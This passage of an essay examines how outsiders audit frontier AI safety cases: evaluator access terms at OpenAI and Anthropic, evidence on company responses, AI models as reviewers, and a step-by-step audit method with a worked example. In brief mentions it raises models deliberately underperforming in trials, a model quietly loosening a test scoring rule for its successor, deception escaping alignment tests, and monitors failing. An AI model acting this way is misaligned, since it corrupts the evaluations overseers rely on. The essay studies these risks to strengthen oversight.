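| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

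The last restriction matters for safety cases about internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety case for internal deployment might depend on the alignment tests, but if Transluce finds that they miss deception in that model, it cannot publish the result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so people with authority over the company could still act on them, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

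Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo cannot find the records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the employee said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep an objection out of the public report by declining to confirm it.

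Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. Von Arx said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might deter an employee with a serious worry about a safety case from making contact.

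OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce can also request more access, and will report what OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. These disclosures help readers more than a general promise of independence does, but only if readers lower their confidence when a reviewer reports that it could not investigate something. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Finding no subversion under those limits would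 be weak evidence that there was none.

The terms came out of a dispute over who controls the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had still sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work, which might prevent leaks but would discourage employees from speaking frankly.

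### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms in October, but those terms still depend on Anthropic's consent.

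Gyges considers METR's closeness to Anthropic the most serious problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also recently received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

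The other complaint is about size. METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff.

METR's conduct answers part of this criticism. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published METR's November finding about the early warning threshold. That finding also depended on private information, which is the best argument for giving reviewers close access. Six people cannot watch a whole company, but they don't need to if they can choose what to inspect and follow up on suspicious answers.

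However, one independent finding does not settle the matter. Friendship is more likely to affect when a reviewer accepts an explanation and stops asking than whether they notice a faulty experiment, and METR has closed some objections based on private answers that nobody else can read. A second reviewer with the same access and no ties to the company could check a sample of those decisions. METR has also worked mostly on models whose risk it considered low, so nobody knows how the arrangement would hold up if a reviewer wanted to stop a profitable release.

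Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people or competitors. Giving it to evaluators is then better than giving it to nobody. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that outsiders cannot yet verify company claims as an auditor would, because the science of losing control of AI is too immature to have settled methods of measurement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot help develop such methods or find out where the reviewers' judgement went wrong. Both arguments can be right, since reviewers need secret evidence for the current decision and the field needs public evidence to improve later ones.

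### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

The last of the four steps may be the weakest. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public responses to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and sorted the findings.

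| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The other 154 significant-risk findings, or 86%, had no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

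Companies may have ignored far fewer than 86% of the serious findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company stated publicly that it was responding to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would appear in the table as having done nothing, so nobody outside the companies can say how many findings were ignored.

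That uncertainty is a problem for anyone relying on a safety case. If the developer made a fix without announcing it, a later reviewer cannot check whether it worked or survived the next model update. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying the fixes and following up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. METR's right to publish gives Anthropic a reason to respond but sets no deadline.

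### AI models as reviewers

AI models could read far more of a safety case than six people can, and developers already use them to suggest objections. Judging which objections and replies are good is a different task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability by asking models to choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

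With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin for each would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only at the edge of what luck could produce. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which could also be luck. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but that progress has evidently not carried over to this test.

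Judging a reply to an objection may be easier than judging a proposal. To compare two proposals, a model has to predict which research will turn out to be more valuable, and experts often disagree about that. But a model can check a reply against a specific objection. It needs no research taste to notice that a log of approvals doesn't answer a complaint that the approvals were hasty. Poor results on *TASTE* are therefore weak evidence that models would fail at this kind of check.

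They are stronger evidence about decisions that need judgement, such as which of 40 objections matters most or whether a residual doubt is small enough to accept. Like choosing between proposals, those decisions can't be settled by a quick check. A better test would give models real objections with sound and defective replies written by people who know which are which. Agreement with experts would be a less reliable standard, since the two safety experts in the study by Rohlinger and colleagues agreed on some questions no more often than chance.

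An AI reviewer also creates an opportunity that a human panel mostly doesn't. The developer can submit a reply, read the criticism, reword the reply and try again within minutes. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a bad reply 10% of the time, and that each rewording is an independent attempt. The chance that it accepts at least one of ten versions is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Rewordings of one reply are not really independent, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because the developer learns from each rejection what the model is likely to accept. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since most writers improve a text until the reviewer stops objecting. An AI reviewer's approval therefore means little unless the developer also discloses how many versions the reviewer rejected and what changed between them.

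## Auditing a list of objections and replies, step by step

An audit works better if the auditors start from the safety case itself and work out what could be wrong with its argument before they test the developer's replies. Reviewers who only confirm that every objection on the developer's list has a reply waste their access, even if it is excellent.

Safety engineers have written most of the advice on how to do this. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, wrote *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) and the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The standard sets out a common way to draw safety arguments and includes a review process that Tim Kelly first published in 2007. Holloway and Wasson's *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (2021) explains how to judge one step of an argument and then the whole of it. Barrett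 and colleagues made recommendations for reviewers after examining the DeepMind case.

In the table, "established" means reviewers in older industries routinely take the step. "Recommended" means published guidance or research advises it, though the evidence that it works may be thin. "New" means the step is a suggestion without such backing.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the decision it serves | Recommended |
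| 2. List objections before reading the developer's list | Recommended |
| 3. Compare the lists | Recommended for hazards, new for objections |
| 4. Tie each objection to the part of the argument it attacks | Recommended |
| 5. Restate each objection in its strongest form | New |
| 6. Check each reply's status and evidence | Established |
| 7. Attack the reply | Recommended |
| 8. Find evidence that several replies share | Recommended |
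| 9. Build a countercase | Recommended |
| 10. Assess the leftover doubts together | Recommended |
| 11. State what would reopen each item | Recommended |

The sequence as a whole is also new and untested. Even the recommended steps have a short record. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls the systematic use of challenges relatively immature, with few public examples from real projects.

### Steps 1 to 3: before reading the developer's list

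The auditors first write down the developer's claim, the system, users and period it covers, and the decision that depends on it. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to find out which risks the case leaves to other safety cases, because some risks may not be covered by any of them. DeepMind's 2025 framework assessed misuse, automated AI research and misalignment separately, so it did not cover harm from a person misusing a misaligned model.

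A developer can make a claim easier to support by weakening it. In their paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. Either claim is legitimate, but auditors should check that decision-makers are relying on the claim the developer chose, not a stronger one.

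The audit's thoroughness should depend on how severe the harm could be, how widely people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could stop it. Car safety engineers use these three factors, and Barrett and colleagues used them to conclude that the DeepMind case needed very rigorous support.

Each auditor then reads the case alone, without the developer's list, and writes down every objection that comes to mind. The auditors discuss their objections only afterwards, so that the first person to speak does not steer the others. In the DeepMind review, reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more problems on first reading. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a new team practise on a small case that others have already reviewed.

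It also helps to ask how harm could occur before looking for faults in the argument. Barrett and colleagues sketched some ways a model could cause harm directly and some ways it could weaken the defences against a later model. For example, a model that helps write safety tests might slightly loosen a scoring rule, and months later its successor might pass a test it should have failed. An auditor who considers only the present model would miss this kind of harm.

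The auditors then open the developer's list and match its rows to their own. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many objections both sides missed. The auditors add any objection that only they found to the list as open, and they should ask whether the developer had considered and rejected it. The SCSC group recommends keeping rejected challenges and the reasons for rejecting them, partly so that later reviewers don't have to raise them again.

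### Steps 4 to 7: testing each reply

An objection's place in the argument determines which claims fail if the objection is right. Barrett and colleagues numbered their defeaters (objections) to match the argument, so D1.1-2 is the second defeater against claim 1.1. If auditors can't find the part of the argument that an objection applies to, either the objection is too vague or the developer never wrote that part down.

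The auditors then restate the objection in its strongest form, starting from the critic's wording. A critic may have made a good point badly, perhaps by citing the wrong study, and the developer could then correct the citation without answering the point. When restating an objection, auditors may replace it with one that nobody raised. Keeping both wordings side by side lets other people check for this.

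Next, the auditors examine the evidence to check that it concerns the right version of the system, that competent people produced it, and that it supports the reply's claims. If a developer must keep evidence confidential, Barrett and colleagues want the developer to say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument.

A reply is a small argument, so the auditors can put to it the four questions that Holloway and Wasson ask about any single step:

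1. **Form:** Does it have one clear conclusion, stated reasoning, at least one premise, and definitions for any unclear terms?
2. **Premises:** Are they believable and relevant?
3. **Reasoning:** Is it relevant and consistent with current knowledge?
4. **Conclusion:** Does the argument justify as much confidence as the decision requires?

A reply of "Noted" fails the first question. The fourth question is the hardest because someone must already have decided how much confidence is enough. Holloway and Wasson assess a whole argument by asking these questions of every step and then checking that every line of reasoning ends in premises the reader believes. They present the method as ready for a trial and do not claim that anyone has used it on a real project.

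A reply that passes can still be open to attack. In an example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, engineers claim to have identified every threat to a system because they held a structured brainstorming session. A critic objects that structured brainstorming is a poor approach, and the engineers reply that the relevant standards recommend it. The critic also identifies a threat missing from the engineers' register, and they reply that it is unrealistic where the system operates.

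The group uses the example to show how to draw challenges in a diagram. Both replies succeed in the example, but an auditor could challenge them. Engineers can use a recommended method badly, so the standards don't show that this session found every threat. The missing threat may well be unrealistic, but if the engineers never thought of it, they may have missed realistic ones too.

Auditors can also ask what a missing test might have found. The SCSC group describes a case where someone claims that software will always return a value but hasn't done the analysis that would detect an endless loop. There may be no evidence against the claim only because nobody has looked where that evidence would be.

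### Steps 8 to 11: looking across the rows

The SCSC group advises checking whether separate lines of argument share an uncertainty. Sorting the rows by evidence shows which replies share sources, but not which share assumptions. Two replies might cite different studies and still both depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

The next step is to develop a countercase. Barrett and colleagues took the idea from a 2020 guide to reviewing cases in the Claims Argument Evidence format, which DeepMind's case also follows. They brainstormed possible countercases and developed the three most promising. With a reply list, auditors could take the weakest replies, assume that the corresponding objections are all correct, and ask whether the developer's evidence would look any different. A countercase can also be narrow. For example, a nuclear assessor might examine only whether a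 reactor's surroundings could interfere with its automatic shutdown.

The auditors then judge the accepted doubts together against one threshold, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise. They should also check whether the reason for accepting a doubt depends on another row. If a developer accepted a doubt because a monitor would catch the problem, that reason no longer holds once someone shows that the monitor doesn't work.

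Finally, every closed item needs a condition that would reopen it. Barrett and colleagues suggest four general triggers: a model update, a jump in ability, a change in how people use the system, and new information about threats. Each is more useful with a specific number or event, such as "the score on this test rises above 30%", and a named person to watch for it.

Reopening an item may come too late to prevent harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers this problem for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which relies partly on being able to shut down its coding system. One objection to that safeguard is that shutting down the system would not remove code already in products the company has shipped.

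### Which objections to examine first

An audit team rarely has time to examine every row equally. It can choose which rows to examine most closely by using the four factors that Barrett and colleagues use to rank defeaters: effect on confidence, effect on the logic, chance of being right, and work to resolve.

One simple way to weigh an objection is to multiply the chance that it is right by how much it would lower confidence if it were. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doubt about the size of a trial has a 40% chance of being right and would lower confidence by 30 percentage points, while a doubt about a mislabelled chart has a 90% chance of being right but would lower confidence by only one point.

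| Objection | Expected loss of confidence | Work to resolve | Expected loss per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial is too small | 12 points | 400 hours | 0.03 points |
| A chart has the wrong label | 0.9 points | 1 hour | 0.9 points |

The trial matters far more than the chart, but the chart comes first if the team divides importance by the work involved. That order is sensible for a developer, and Barrett and colleagues designed their ranking to help developers use staff time efficiently. But a developer who always chose the task with the most benefit per hour of work could reach the release date with only the hardest and most important objections unanswered.

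Auditors should therefore decide what matters using the first three factors, and use the amount of work only to plan their time. An objection that breaks the logic of the argument should come first whatever its score, because the confidence figures mean little until someone repairs the logic. After the auditors have chosen the weakest parts of the case themselves, they can ask the developer which parts it thinks are weakest. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order in their DeepMind review so that the developer's answer does not influence the reviewers' choice.

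### What Defeater Cards record

A short table has little room for the information that an audit needs. Gohar and colleagues designed their Defeater Cards for this purpose after reviewing 46 papers, from which they drew 16 requirements for a good record. Each card answers six questions about an objection:

| Question | What the card records |
|---|---|
| What? | The objection, the claim or evidence it attacks, and how someone found it |
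| Why? | The reasons for it, its assumptions, and how serious it is |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any automated tools |
| When? | What triggers the problem, how often, and at what stage |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions of use |
| How? | The fix or monitoring, how reliable it is, its limits, and the remaining risk |

The cards also have a version number, a date and a status. Gohar and colleagues tried them on a drone that detects other aircraft and on a molecular program, a set of DNA strands that react in a designed sequence. The trials showed that the format can be used in two very different fields and reveals assumptions the original safety arguments left unstated. But the researchers filled in the cards themselves and left studies with other users to future work.

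The two published cards are also good practice for an auditor. The drone card lists radar clutter among the causes of the sensors' disagreement, but the fix for this objection, which is still open, deals only with the sun. The paper's text and the card also give different numbers for the challenged claim.

The molecular card has the status "mitigated". The objection is that the DNA circuit may lose information about the order in which its inputs arrive. The researchers saw this consistently when the short sections where strands bind were six or seven units long, yet the fix allows lengths of five to seven. The fix also standardises the concentrations, which may be enough, and timing in the retests stayed within 5% of the prediction, but the card gives no reason why lengths of six and seven are now acceptable. It also lists remaining risks, including sensitivity to temperature and timing errors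 that may build up when circuits are linked.

"Mitigated" can therefore mean that a fix exists, that the fix works, or that someone has accepted the remaining risk. The template has no separate field for who accepted that risk, and an AI developer who adopts it should add one. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out or misclassifies objections to make a case look robust. A detailed card makes misclassification easier to detect, but it doesn't help detect objections that were left out.

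### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model to the public for a year. In its safety case, the company claims that the model cannot give someone without specialist training serious help with a biological weapon. The company defines serious help as raising the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in exercise by at least 20 percentage points.

The evidence comes from two studies. In a trial, 40 novices tried the exercise with the model and 40 without it. Separately, outside experts spent two weeks trying to get serious help from the model. The company lists six objections and marks all of them closed:

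| Objection | Company's reply |
|---|---|
| The graders may have favoured one group | Outside specialists regraded every answer without knowing the group, with the same result |
| The trial may be too small | The difference between the groups was not statistically significant |
| The model may have refused to help in the trial | The experts used a version trained not to refuse and still got no serious help |
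| Users may connect the model to search tools | The experts had search tools and still got no serious help |
| Customers may train the model further on their own material | The company will not offer this at release |
| New public information may make the model more helpful later | The head of safety accepted this risk because the model is far below the threshold. The company will retest it every three months |

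The auditors wrote their own list of objections before seeing the company's. Their list includes an objection the company missed, which is that the novices without the model were free to use other companies' chatbots. The trial therefore measured how much more the new model helps than existing chatbots do, but the claim is about how much it helps in total. The company could instead claim that its model adds little to what people can already get, but it would then have to explain why that justifies releasing it.

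The auditors accept the reply about grading after checking the records and finding that the specialists had no ties to the company and could not tell which group an answer came from.

The reply about the trial's size fails. Four of the 40 novices without the model completed the exercise (10%), and so did eight of the 40 with it (20%). An approximate 95% range for the true difference is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/40 + 0.2 × 0.8/40) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.155

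or from −5.5 to +25.5 percentage points. The trial cannot rule out that the model makes no difference, which is all that "not statistically significant" means here. It also cannot rule out a rise of 20 points, the company's own definition of serious help. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 5 to 15 points, which would answer this objection.

The critic who raised the possibility of refusals had written that the model might have refused "or done badly on purpose", but the company's list left out the second possibility. Training a model not to refuse doesn't show that it is doing its best, so the reply answers only part of the objection.

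The replies about refusals and search tools also cite the same two weeks of work by the experts. According to the test records, the experts used a version of the model from six weeks before the final one, and the company gave the model more scientific training in between. Neither reply answers its objection until experts test the final version, so this check reopens two of the six rows.

The reply about further training by customers is true on the day of release, but the company plans to start selling this service in the fourth month. The objection can stay closed if the company limits the claim and the release decision to the first three months, and reopens the objection if it offers the service earlier.

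The last reply accepts the risk because the model is supposedly far below the threshold, but the trial does not show that. The reply otherwise has what a proper acceptance needs, including a named owner and a schedule for retesting. The head of safety has to reconsider the risk once better evidence exists.

The auditors build a countercase by combining the open objections. Suppose nobody in the comparison group would have completed the exercise without another chatbot. The model's total effect would then be the full 20 points, which counts as serious help. Suppose also that the experts failed because they had a weaker version of the model. The company would still have recorded the same results, so the auditors cannot tell from its evidence whether the model is safe or exceeds the limit.

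| Objection | Status after the audit |
|---|---|
| Biased grading | Refuted |
| Small trial | Open |
| Refusals or deliberate underperformance | Open |
| Search tools | Open |
| Further training by customers | Closed for three months, if the company narrows its claim |
| New public information | Open, because the acceptance relied on the trial |
| Comparison group used other chatbots | Open, and missing from the company's list |

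The case does not establish its claim, so the company should not release the model based on it. But the auditors have not shown that the model is dangerous. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists four ways to deal with gaps like these: change the system, limit its use, change the argument, or gather more evidence. The company could repeat the experts' work on the final model and run a larger trial without other chatbots, though it would still need separate evidence about deliberate underperformance. If it can't wait, it could release the model only to customers it has vetted, or argue that its safeguards would block dangerous requests. Each of those would require a new argument, which would need its own audit.

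In their paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues advise showing executives pictures rather than text where possible. Here, a diagram of the argument with the failed replies marked would make it obvious that both studies supporting the claim are in doubt.

### When to stop

Revising a safety case to meet one objection gives critics something new to object to. The SCSC group acknowledges that this could go on forever and suggests applying a fixed set of prompts, called guidewords, to every part of the argument. The audit ends when the team has applied every prompt to every part. With seven prompts, an argument with 60 parts would require 420 questions, which would take 35 hours at five minutes each.

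This gives the audit a definite end, but the group notes that "enough has been done" is a valid claim only if the set of prompts is complete. A tired auditor could also answer all 420 questions without thinking hard about any of them. Holloway and Wasson suspect that questions are less likely than criteria to encourage a "checklist mentality", though they admit they have no evidence for this.

Auditors can usually stop much sooner when a case fails than when it passes. One sustained objection to something that the conclusion needs is enough to send the case back, and further work on the remaining rows may be wasted if the developer is about to rewrite them. To pass a case, a reasonable but untested rule would require all of the following:

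- The team has examined every part of the argument, including any claim that a list is complete.
- No objection that could change the decision is open.
- The accepted doubts together fall below the agreed threshold.
- A new reviewer with a different background has spent a fixed time on the case and found nothing that would change the decision.

If time runs out first, the auditors should report that the developer has not established the claim, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

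### Fitting an audit into a release schedule

One round of the DeepMind review took three months. At that pace, a review that started on release day would have finished with only one of the case's four months left.

The pace was slow mainly because the reviewers worked part-time. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks work 78 days in total. Full-time, they could do the same work in 13 days if they never had to wait for one another or for the developer. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster cycle is possible and how many rounds a case would need.

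The developer can save the auditors a lot of time by keeping up-to-date descriptions of the system and its risks, along with a full record for each objection, and handing them over on the first day. Barrett and colleagues had to describe the system and its risks themselves. Auditors can also begin before the model is finished. In the worked example, they could have pointed out the problems with the trial's size and comparison group while the company was still planning the trial, when the problems would have been much easier to fix.

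A two-day audit could still be useful. The team could write its own objections on the first morning, choose the three most damaging, and spend the rest of the time tracing the evidence behind the replies to them. In the example, this could have exposed the inadequate trial and the outdated model version. But an audit this short could only fail a case or report that it had found no fatal problem in the three places it checked, so the company would still need a full audit for the case to pass.

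A developer with AI tools could answer an auditor's objections within minutes, but the auditor may need days to check whether the answers are true. A company that wants a meaningful audit should therefore schedule the release late enough to give the auditors time to check its replies.
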